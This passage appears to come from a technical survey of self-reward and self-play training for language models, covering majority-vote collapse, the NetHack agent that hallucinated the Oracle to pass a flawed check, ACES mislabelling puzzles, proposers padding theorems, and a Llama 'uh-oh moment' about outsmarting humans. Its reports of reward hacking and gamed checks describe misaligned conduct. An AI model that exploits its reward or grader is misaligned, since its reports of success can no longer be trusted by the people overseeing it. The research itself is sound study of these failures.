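If people set the final goal and can check the result, it may not matter whether they can read the steps. Nobody asks a person loading a dishwasher to explain each finger movement. A simulated robot that crosses a maze using unreadable subgoals has still crossed it, and the success rates above measure exactly what the researchers wanted.

The steps matter more when the final goal leaves out something that people care about. A picture of a loaded dishwasher does not show what the robot knocked over on the way, and a planner that minimises only the distance to that picture is not penalised for a detour through the flowerbed. This is the omitted-feature problem from the theory of proxies. Readable subgoals would not remove it, but someone could object to a subgoal such as "drive through the flowerbed" before the robot carried it out.

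Even when people can decode the subgoals, it is hard for them to object in time. Hafner and colleagues suggest that decoded pictures could help people investigate failures, and might let a person or a program intervene while the agent is running. In their maze, the robot acted 50 times a second and received a new subgoal every eight actions, or about six per second. No person could approve pictures at that rate, so a program would have to do most of the monitoring, and someone would have to specify what it should detect.

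Slower, higher-level plans are easier to review. In the maze task of Zhang and colleagues, the top level of the three-level system planned at most five steps ahead, each covering 20 of the robot's actions. Someone could look through up to five pictures and reject a bad route before the robot set off. However, the top level keeps the robot's position and drops details that change faster. In a home, its pictures could show that the robot will pass through the kitchen, but probably not how close its arm will come to the glasses.

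## Rewards a model computes from its own answers and judgements

People can usually check whether an agent with unreadable subgoals finished its task, even if it took a bad route. With self-reward, the model does that check itself. Developers want this because training a language model on maths problems normally requires a correct answer for every problem, and correct answers get scarcer as the problems get harder. A model that could tell its good answers from its bad ones could keep improving after people ran out of answers to give it.

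### Agreement, confidence and self-grading

The simplest self-reward is agreement. The model attempts the same question $G$ times, and each attempt earns the share of attempts that reached the same final answer:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{n(a_i)}{G}$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of attempt $y_i$, and $n(a_i)$ is the number of attempts that gave that answer. Majority voting instead gives a reward of 1 to every attempt with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. Both rewards assume that correct attempts reach the same answer and incorrect attempts reach many different ones.

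A confidence reward needs only one attempt. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The reward can be the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it and $\pi$ is the model's probability. A close relative rewards low entropy, meaning that the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step:

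$$r(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Another variant, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal for all tokens.

In self-grading, the model receives the question and its own attempt, along with an instruction to judge the attempt. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model's verdict is ``correct''} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

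The household robot that photographs the living room and judges whether it looks tidy is grading itself in this way.

### A question with three answers

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, A, with probability 0.4, the right answer, B, with probability 0.3, and another wrong answer, C, with probability 0.3. Over many attempts, the agreement reward for each answer is simply its probability, so the average reward is

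$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$$

Reinforcement learning makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A's reward is 0.06 above the average, while B's and C's are each 0.04 below it. Training therefore makes A more likely, which raises A's reward in the next round.

Suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by its reward divided by the average reward. Real training takes much smaller steps in the same direction.

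| Updates | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The model's accuracy on this question falls from 30% to 1% while its reward nearly triples. Majority voting pushes the model towards A even more strongly. With enough attempts, A always wins the vote, so its reward is 0.6 above the average and the reward for every other answer is 0.4 below it.

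If the right answer had started at 0.4, the same arithmetic would have raised accuracy from 40% to 98%. This is why self-reward can help even though the model receives no new information. If the right answer leads at 0.4 on 60 of 100 such questions and trails at 0.3 on the other 40, accuracy rises from 36% to nearly 60%, because the model now almost always gives the answer that was initially most likely. It also becomes almost certain of a wrong answer on the other 40 questions.

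He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), call this effect sharpening. They analyse majority voting with the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, weighted by $\beta$. If each round of training ran to its optimum and the majority answer never changed, the odds of that answer would grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ per round, until the model gave no other answer. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 maths problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

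### Accuracy rises, then falls

In long training runs, accuracy often rises and then falls, whereas sharpening alone would let it level off. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote over 32 attempts per problem and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At its peak, the model scored about twice as high as before training. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers.

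The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, then collapsed just as the model's self-reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model answered every problem with incoherent text and the number 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the self-reward, since a model that gives the same answer to everything always agrees with itself. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

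He et al. tested whether a different self-reward or more careful tuning would prevent this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five agreement and confidence rewards, varying the batch size, the number of attempts and other settings. Nearly every configuration eventually got worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways. Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the product, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewards averaged over tokens led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested, and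 majority voting worked only for a model with extra mathematical pretraining. How long a self-reward remains useful therefore depends heavily on the model.

He and colleagues turn this dependence into a measurement by counting the updates a model goes through before fewer than 1% of its self-rewards match the true ones. Across seven models, those that took more updates to reach this point also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The test as defined needs correct answers because it compares self-rewards with true ones, but developers could run it without them if they replaced the 1% check with some other sign of collapse.

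Several remedies keep most of the gain. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers, about 1% of DAPO, was enough to show when to stop training. Training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy when they took the majority answers from the original model once and never updated them. Fixed labels remove the incentive to give one answer to everything, but they keep the original model's mistakes. Training also stayed stable for three passes when they used only the easiest third of the problems, which they could pick without knowing any answers by measuring how strongly the model's attempts agreed.

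### Right reasoning, answer 0

A collapsed model may still be able to solve the problems. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by majority vote, and it improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. They print two of its answers from update 846. In one, about preparing a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly works out that it needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, about the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and friction, it derives the right formula and again answers 0. Both attempts received the full reward because all the other attempts at the same question also gave 0.

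Someone who read only the final answers would conclude that the model had lost its knowledge of science, but its working was still usable. The model that answered 1, by contrast, had working that had become incoherent as well.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model that answered 0 to every maths problem would earn full reward under majority voting. They proposed rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer. After each step of an attempt, their method measures the probability the model assigns to each final answer its attempts produced. An attempt scores well if its own final answer is the most probable one after most steps and becomes so early. This pattern is more common in correct attempts. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 51.2% on a set of maths problems when trained with this reward and 51.8% when trained on correct answers.

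Such a reward could penalise the first few attempts that reason towards 68.4 and answer 0, since their steps favour a different answer. But it compares only answers that appear among the attempts, so once every attempt ends in 0, it can no longer penalise the mismatch. The method would have to correct the model before then.

Whether self-reward helps also depends on the model's earlier training. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B gained from majority voting only if it had first trained on solutions with the reasoning written out. Training on the same problems with the reasoning left out didn't help. Extra pretraining on mathematical text increased the gain but could not replace training on the written-out reasoning.

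### How problems drag one another down

Sharpening explains why a model becomes sure of a wrong answer to one question, but not why it would give the same answer to every question. It also doesn't explain another result from He and colleagues, who ran 600 updates on random subsets of DAPO. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but consistently collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the fact that all the problems train the same network. Some of what the network learns affects only one problem. Other changes, such as a general preference for the answer 0, affect every problem at once. In Ding's simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −. The model's leaning on problem $i$ is

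$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. A positive $z_i$ means that the model prefers +. With majority voting over three attempts, the average push on a problem is

$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $p$ is the probability of answering +. The push favours whichever answer is ahead and fades as the model becomes certain. At a learning rate $\eta$, the leaning changes at the rate

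$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N} F(z_i) + \eta \lambda^2 \langle F \rangle$$

where $\langle F \rangle$ is the average push over all the problems. The first term is sharpening. It gets weaker as $N$ grows because each problem makes up a smaller part of the training. The second term is the shared drift, and every problem contributes to it, so its strength doesn't depend on $N$.

If half the problems lean each way, the average push is zero and nothing drifts. But suppose chance tips all of them slightly towards +. Where the model is undecided, the problems leaning towards + now push harder and those leaning towards − push less, so the tilt grows. This continues until the model gives its preferred answers a probability of about 79%, after which the tilt shrinks. Sharpening therefore has to make the model confident about the individual problems before the tilt becomes large enough to flip them.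 More problems mean slower sharpening, which gives the tilt more time. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the chance tilt, $a$ is the initial strength of the leanings, and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the largest value that $F$ reaches.

In a simulation with $\lambda = 0.1$ and initial preferences of about 62% to 38%, the critical number was around 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near its starting level of 80%. Above it, every problem ended up with the same answer, and accuracy fell to 50% while the self-reward rose to 0.999. Larger batches had only a small effect.

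Ding also trained a small neural network to say which half of a six-digit number has the larger digit sum. A version built so that nothing could push all the answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding added a shared push, the collapse returned. This is good evidence that a shared push can cause collapse, but the theory was poor at predicting which networks would collapse. Forecasts based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no better than always forecasting collapse. In one setup where the theory predicted no risk of collapse, 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

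Rewarding the small network for giving + and − equally often across the batch stopped it from giving every question the same answer. Its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned another rule that produced balanced answers but was unrelated to digit sums. Preventing one visible form of collapse is therefore not enough to keep the answers relevant to the question.

### When wrong votes cancel out

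If majority voting can go so wrong, it is odd that it works nearly as well as correct answers early in training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of problems. Each problem calls for some change to the network, known as its gradient, and training adds up the gradients of the whole batch. If the majority answer is right, the vote and the correct answer produce the same gradient. The two totals therefore differ only by an error $E$ from problems where the majority was wrong:

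$$G_{\text{vote}} = G_{\text{true}} + E$$

If these errors point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their total grows only like $\sqrt{B}$ for a batch of $B$ problems. The gradients from correct answers share a direction, so their total eventually grows like $B$. In a large enough batch, they outweigh the errors even if many votes are wrong.

Measurements on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters are consistent with this explanation. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from wrong votes were about as unrelated to one another as the gradients from a random reward. In all five models, the estimated average update from voting pointed in the same direction as the average update from correct answers, within measurement error.

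They also flipped some of the correct reward labels, either at random or by a shared rule that picked the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the estimated alignment with the true update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Noise can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Labels flipped | At random | By response length |
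|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The same number of wrong labels could leave training on course or send it slightly backwards, depending on whether the mistakes had something in common. Majority voting scored 0.997 on the same responses. A self-certainty reward scored 0.90 because it favours confident responses on every problem.

The question with three answers loses its right answer when the model trains on it alone, but in a batch of 256 problems, its own gradient has almost no effect on it compared with those of the other 255. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the update from voting would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong. On difficult test problems, 13 of the 66 with a wrong majority answer had a right one after 20 updates, about three times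 as many as sampling new answers without training would produce. Training on one problem can therefore correct the answer to another, which the arithmetic for a single question leaves out.

Rewards based on voting helped less than rewards based on correct answers. After 20 updates, the majority answer was correct on 77.2% of test problems with voting and 84.5% with correct answers, up from 74.7% before the updates.

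### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts largely agree that the danger arises when many problems push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues find almost no shared error early in training, and Ding describes how a small shared bias could grow later. Voting can therefore track correct answers at first and still lead to collapse later.

Wilson and colleagues' own data contain hints of such growth. Over nine successive updates, the errors had an average alignment of 0.03 with one another, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the true gradients. They also built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. After update 15 the model's answers became sharply more random, which the researchers did not analyse. The run lasted 20 updates of 256 problems each, or about 5,100 problems in total. The Qwen2.5-Math-7B run peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600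 problems, so this run may have stopped shortly before performance began to decline. Nobody has yet measured the alignment of the errors through a collapse.

They do differ over which training sets are risky. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied problems because they expect a model's errors to accumulate when it revisits the same ones. In Ding's theory, the danger comes from a large set of problems on which the model is undecided, which suggests training in small portions or starting with problems on which the model is already confident. The existing experiments fit Ding's theory better. The model trained on 32 problems saw each one 600 times without collapsing, while training on the full DAPO set caused collapse within about four passes. The success of training on the easiest third of DAPO also fits the theory.

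But the stable runs were safe only in that accuracy on other problems held up. When He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, the model converged on those wrong answers and still improved on separate tests. Someone who wanted answers to those 32 problems would have been worse off.

### Grading a number puzzle

Unlike agreement and confidence rewards, self-grading involves judging whether an answer is correct. It may work better when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution takes a search, but checking one takes only a line of arithmetic. They trained two small models on 4,000 puzzles, with each model judging its own solutions.

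Both models did much better with self-grading than with a confidence reward. Around update 200, their verdicts became less accurate as training began to exploit the grader, but accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising the whole time. A version of the smaller model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two grading prompts. The version without that training succeeded with only one of them.

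He and colleagues classify self-grading as an external reward, alongside compilers and proof checkers. That seems too favourable to self-grading, since a compiler's result stays the same however the model changes, while a model's grade depends on its training and the wording of the prompt. Countdown is also an unusually favourable test, because its arithmetic could correct a lenient grader. Judging whether a living room is tidy involves no such check, and gaps in the robot's concept of tidiness would affect both its cleaning and its grading.

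### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

One way to stop a model from shifting its own standard is to keep the judge separate and fixed. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues did this for *NetHack*, a long and difficult dungeon game drawn in text symbols. They showed the language model Llama 2 pairs of messages from the game and asked which one suggested more progress. They then trained a reward function $R$ to reproduce its choices, so that

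$$P(m_1 \text{ preferred to } m_2) = \frac{e^{R(m_1)}}{e^{R(m_1)} + e^{R(m_2)}}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two messages. A separate agent then played the game and earned this reward, which also shrank when the same message kept appearing. The language model never played, and the agent's training never changed the language model.

An agent trained on the reward alone achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. The researchers also added this reward to those of particular tasks, including finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The agent must survive for a long time to reach her, and the task itself gives no reward along the way.

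The agent learned to complete this task without going to the Oracle. It killed a fungus that contains a hallucinogen and ate the corpse. In *NetHack*, a hallucinating player sees monsters as randomly changing characters. The agent stayed close to a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle, which counted as completing the task.

The false success came from a flaw in the task's check, which tested the symbol displayed beside the agent rather than which character was really there. Any player, including a human, could have passed it with the same trick. No improvement to the language model's judgement would have fixed this flaw. Checking the Oracle's true position would have stopped the hallucination from counting as success.

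The learned reward encouraged the agent to survive, fight and explore, which made a long and elaborate trick possible. An agent with only the task's reward would rarely live long enough to discover it. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because the two rewards produced the behaviour together but not separately. The case suggests that a helpful self-generated or learned reward can make an agent capable enough to exploit a flaw that had been harmless until then. It is only weak evidence that a language model's judgements of progress are wrong.

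## Training problems a model invents for itself

In most self-reward experiments, people still supplied the questions, even when the model marked its own answers. This limits how far training can go, because a model learns little from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. Self-play training tries to remove this limit by having language models write the problems as well as solve them, so the problems can get harder as the solver improves.

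### Propose, run, solve

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model in both roles on short Python programs. Each round has four steps.

1. The model sees a few of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program $p$ and an input $i$, such as a function that adds the two largest numbers in a list, and the list 4, 1, 3.
2. Python runs the program and records the output, $o = p(i)$, which is 7 here. The system discards the problem if the program crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
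3. The model attempts the problem with one part missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces the output, or write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer. Any input that gives 7 counts as correct, and a program must also work on examples that the solver has not seen.
4. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for well-chosen problems.

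Checking answers with Python is a form of grounding, which means tying a reward or a task to a check the model cannot influence. The "zero" in the name refers to the training problems. The first was a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model invented the rest. But the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and people chose the programming language, the three types of problem, the checks and the instructions.

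### How hard a problem should be

To score a problem, the system has the solver attempt it $n$ times and calculates the share of correct answers, $\bar r$. The proposer then earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring problems of moderate difficulty, although the highest reward goes to a problem that the solver gets right only once. The two descriptions are compatible because of luck. If the solver's true chance of success is $q$, it fails every attempt with probability $(1-q)^n$, and the proposer then earns nothing. The expected reward is therefore

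$$(1-q) - (1-q)^n$$

| True chance of success | Expected reward, 8 attempts | Expected reward, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 6% | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 26% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The number of attempts determines how hard the invented problems will be. With eight attempts, the best problem for the proposer is one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64, the best problem is one it gets right about a sixteenth of the time.

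### Gains on mathematics and code

The table gives average scores on six maths tests and three coding tests that people had written.

| Starting model | Maths before | Maths after | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 20.2 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 | 28.5 | 31.6 |

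The models improved more at maths than at coding, although they had practised only on code. Models that other researchers had trained on human-selected coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points on maths. Across both subjects, the 7B coding model scored 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size and kind, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. Some models trained on maths problems still scored higher on maths, at up to 45.8.

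The proposer's reward contributed little to these gains. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer with its written instructions, the overall average for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The average was lower still, at 43.8, when the proposer could no longer see its earlier problems. Variety therefore seems to have mattered more than the reward for difficulty, at least in this model. In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, also titled *Absolute Zero*, one commentator doubted that undirected problem-finding matters much. Another study had found similar gains from repeating one or two questions and from training on thousands.

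### The "uh-oh moment"

While inventing problems, the Llama model sometimes wrote text that worried the researchers. The published example describes a plan to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function meant "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

The passage echoes its instructions, which ask for a program that demands "deep algorithmic reasoning" and explain that a "test subject" will face it in an I.Q. test. The aim of outsmarting people and machines exaggerates that assignment. Zhao and colleagues do not compare the text with what the same model wrote before training, so we cannot tell whether self-play made it more likely. One plan for one problem also does not amount to a lasting goal. The passage is still a reason for some concern. The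 proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate, not on the reasons for wanting a hard problem, so training would reinforce this kind of text if it happened to accompany well-rewarded problems.

A commentator on LessWrong worried that a solver might do badly on a problem because the problem looks unethical, for instance by resembling hacking. The proposer would then earn more for unethical-looking problems, and training would reward the solver for overcoming its reluctance. The commentator feared that this could spread to other behaviour, as happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code. Zhao and colleagues don't report seeing this, but their reward formula doesn't distinguish a reluctant solver from one that can't solve the problem.

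### Hard problems that teach nothing

Difficulty is a proxy for how much a problem teaches. Some problems are hard because they require an idea the solver lacks, and others because they are long, convoluted or badly worded. A household robot could make laying the table harder by requiring itself to arrange the forks in order of weight. It would fail more often at first, but practising the harder version would hardly help it lay a table.

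Zhao and colleagues saw a mild form of this. The proposer's programs scored higher on measures of complexity as training went on, and they were slightly more complex than the solver's own programs for the same functions.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters for long enough to see the problem become severe. The aim was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed list of 3,323 targets, using invented theorems as stepping stones. The targets came mostly from school and competition mathematics, and all the theorems were written in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. Each round went as follows.

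1. The solver attempts every target eight times.
2. For each target that it has never proved, the proposer reads the target and writes a related theorem that should be easier.
3. The solver attempts the invented theorems eight times each, and Lean checks all the proofs.
4. A third copy of the original model, called the Guide, scores each invented theorem for relevance and clarity.
5. Training updates the solver on correct proofs of theorems that it proves at most half the time, and updates the proposer on the reward below.

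The proposer's reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$$

Here $R_{\text{solve}}$ is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of its round. Otherwise it is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate. The Guide's part is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

with relevance from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to 0.

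Suppose an invented theorem is clearly relevant (4), simple (0) and free of redundancy (0), and the solver proves it in three of eight attempts. Its solve-rate reward is 0.625 and its reward from the Guide is 7, so it earns $0.625 \times 7 \approx 4.4$. A tangled theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts has a higher solve-rate reward, 0.875, but the Guide gives it zero, so it earns nothing. If the system added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, the tangled theorem would still earn something for being hard.

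### What happened without the Guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score, the proposer began to write theorems with long conclusions of the form "A or B or C". These theorems eventually made up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. This was a success by the solve-rate measure, because the solver now had many more theorems of suitable difficulty to train on, but the solver proved fewer of the targets.

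The Guide modestly increased the share of targets proved. The researchers fitted curves to estimate the share each version would eventually prove, which was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this one is only just large enough to take seriously, though the guided version was also ahead throughout training. Showing the proposer a target mattered more. Without a target or a Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the list. The invented problems were therefore relevant mostly because of the targets people chose, and the Guide helped to preserve that relevance.

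Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the invented theorems, and repeatedly revised the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The final instructions specifically penalise either-or conclusions, so the scarcity of these conclusions in the guided run shows that the proposer adapted to the instructions. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' broader hypothesis that a language model can tell which problems are useful stepping stones. They also expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest targets, because what makes a good stepping stone will change as the solver improves.

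After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters could in four attempts at each. However, the small model's total counts every target it proved at any point in training, during which it made about 1,600 attempts at each. The result reflects concentrated practice on a fixed list and does not show that the small model is better at mathematics in general. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same list is a fairer comparison. Guided self-play passed that method's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. It eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never proved, although it generated about twice as many answers than ordinary training did.

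The solver can also break the loop. With a different training rule, it soon wrote nearly the same proof on every attempt at a given theorem. Most theorems then had a success rate of either 0 or 1, so the proposer earned almost no reward and stopped learning.

### Simple puzzles with impressive labels

Adding a judge gives the proposer something new to exploit. ACES, a 2024 system, uses language models to write programming puzzles and label them by the skills they require. It tries to fill an archive with as many combinations of skills as possible. The generator filled the archive partly by mislabelling simple puzzles. Dharna and colleagues cite ACES as an example of language models manipulating a labelling system to improve their apparent performance.

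Ten skills can be combined in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. Finding a good puzzle for each combination would be very hard, but the generator could fill the whole archive with one trivial puzzle if the labeller accepted 1,024 different descriptions of it. Checking that every puzzle has a solution would not prevent this, since the trivial puzzle has one. A fix has to make the label depend on something the generator cannot simply assert. For example, a separate program could solve each puzzle, and the system could label the puzzle with a skill only if the working solutions used it.

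### The gate

A gate is a filter that determines which self-invented problems may be used for training. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gate or the reward keeps self-play stable. They trained a 4B model to invent Python programs and predict their output. Their gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without the gate, any response in the right format could enter the training pool.

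They also varied the rewards. A grounded solver earned reward for matching the program's real output, and an ungrounded one for agreeing with its own other attempts. Both kinds of proposer earned more when the solver failed. For a grounded proposer, failure meant not matching the real output, and for an ungrounded one it meant not matching the answer the proposer had claimed. To test whether quirks of Python affected the results, the researchers repeated the experiment in a twin task, which used a small arithmetic language where every accepted program gives exactly one whole number. The table shows final accuracy for the seven configurations. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the twin task.

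| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the model learned in every training run that used the gate, and training collapsed in every run without it, whatever the reward. Without the gate, the training pool filled with programs whose output depended on things like the arbitrary order in which Python lists the members of a set. A model can learn little from a reward, even one based on the real output, when that output can change each time the program runs.

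Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate is sufficient for stability and that no reward is sufficient without it. The twin task supports a narrower claim, that grounded solvers need problems with one definite answer and a gate is one way to get them. In that task, grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate because the language ruled out ambiguous answers.

The ungrounded solvers stayed stable behind the gate, which is surprising because agreement rewards led to collapse in many of the earlier experiments. Short training may be part of the reason. These runs covered at most 5,600 problems (700 updates of eight problems each), and one of the earlier models trained by majority vote began to decline only after more than 6,000. A longer run might still collapse with the gate on.

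### A better proposer and a faster collapse

Without the gate, an ungrounded solver in Python collapsed sooner when its proposer was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to reach the same wrong answer across attempts.

This explanation is doubtful. Elsewhere they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which suggests that cleaner programs should slow the collapse. The twin task is also evidence against it, since the ungrounded solver ended at 0.38 with a grounded proposer and 0.18 with an ungrounded one. The safer conclusion is that giving the proposer better information is not enough to protect a solver rewarded for agreeing with itself.

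### Small leaks

A real gate will sometimes admit bad problems. Pu and colleagues simulated this with both roles ungrounded, using a leak rate $\varepsilon$, the chance that a program that fails the check gets in anyway.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, accuracy on separate test problems hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with $\varepsilon = 0.20$ but only 0.004 with $\varepsilon = 0.40$, so someone who watched only the test score would have had almost no warning of the collapse. A broader score that included other kinds of test was even less informative. It was still slightly above its starting level when accuracy on output prediction was already nearly zero.

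In another run, the gate was strict for 150 updates and then leaked at 5%. Accuracy kept pace with the strict run until update 400, but at update 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. Oddly, this did more damage than the same leak from the beginning, which may mean that results vary a good deal from run to run. The experiment gives no support for relaxing the gate once a model seems stable.

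A strict gate does not sustain learning indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving after it had exhausted the older ones. Pu and colleagues recommend occasionally adding problems from outside.

### Valid but irrelevant

A gate of this kind establishes that a problem is valid, meaning that it has a definite answer that a program can check, but not that anyone would want the answer. The household robot could ask itself how many forks in a row of forty point left and check its answer perfectly. The gate would admit the same question about a new row of forks every day.

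The unguided run on theorems is the clearest evidence that a problem can be valid without being useful for training. Lean checked every proof, and the proposer earned reward only for theorems that the solver had proved. The theorems that came to dominate the run were therefore valid but poor practice for the targets, and a stricter proof checker would not have changed that.

In the Python experiments, people had ensured much of the tasks' relevance in advance. Predicting what a program does is useful to programmers, and practice at it carries over to other tasks. Pu and colleagues' gated models also got better at finding inputs and writing code. A proposer limited to the rules of an invented card game could pass an equally strict gate without teaching the solver anything people need.

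People can also convey relevance through examples. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had language models invent 1,000 requests under different conditions. They measured variety with a score that roughly counts the distinct kinds of request. Without examples, two of the most varied models scored 11 and 12. When the proposer could draw on a collection of example tasks, the score rose to 29, and the requests moved closer to the examples in meaning. These measurements don't show whether training on the requests would help.

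### Problems without a right answer

Yu and colleagues also surveyed the research on self-play and found that it concentrates on subjects where answers can be checked, such as maths and code. In other subjects, even difficulty is hard to define. If a solver fails seven out of eight attempts at a proof, that failure rate is a measure of the proof's difficulty, but there is no comparable count for a wedding speech.

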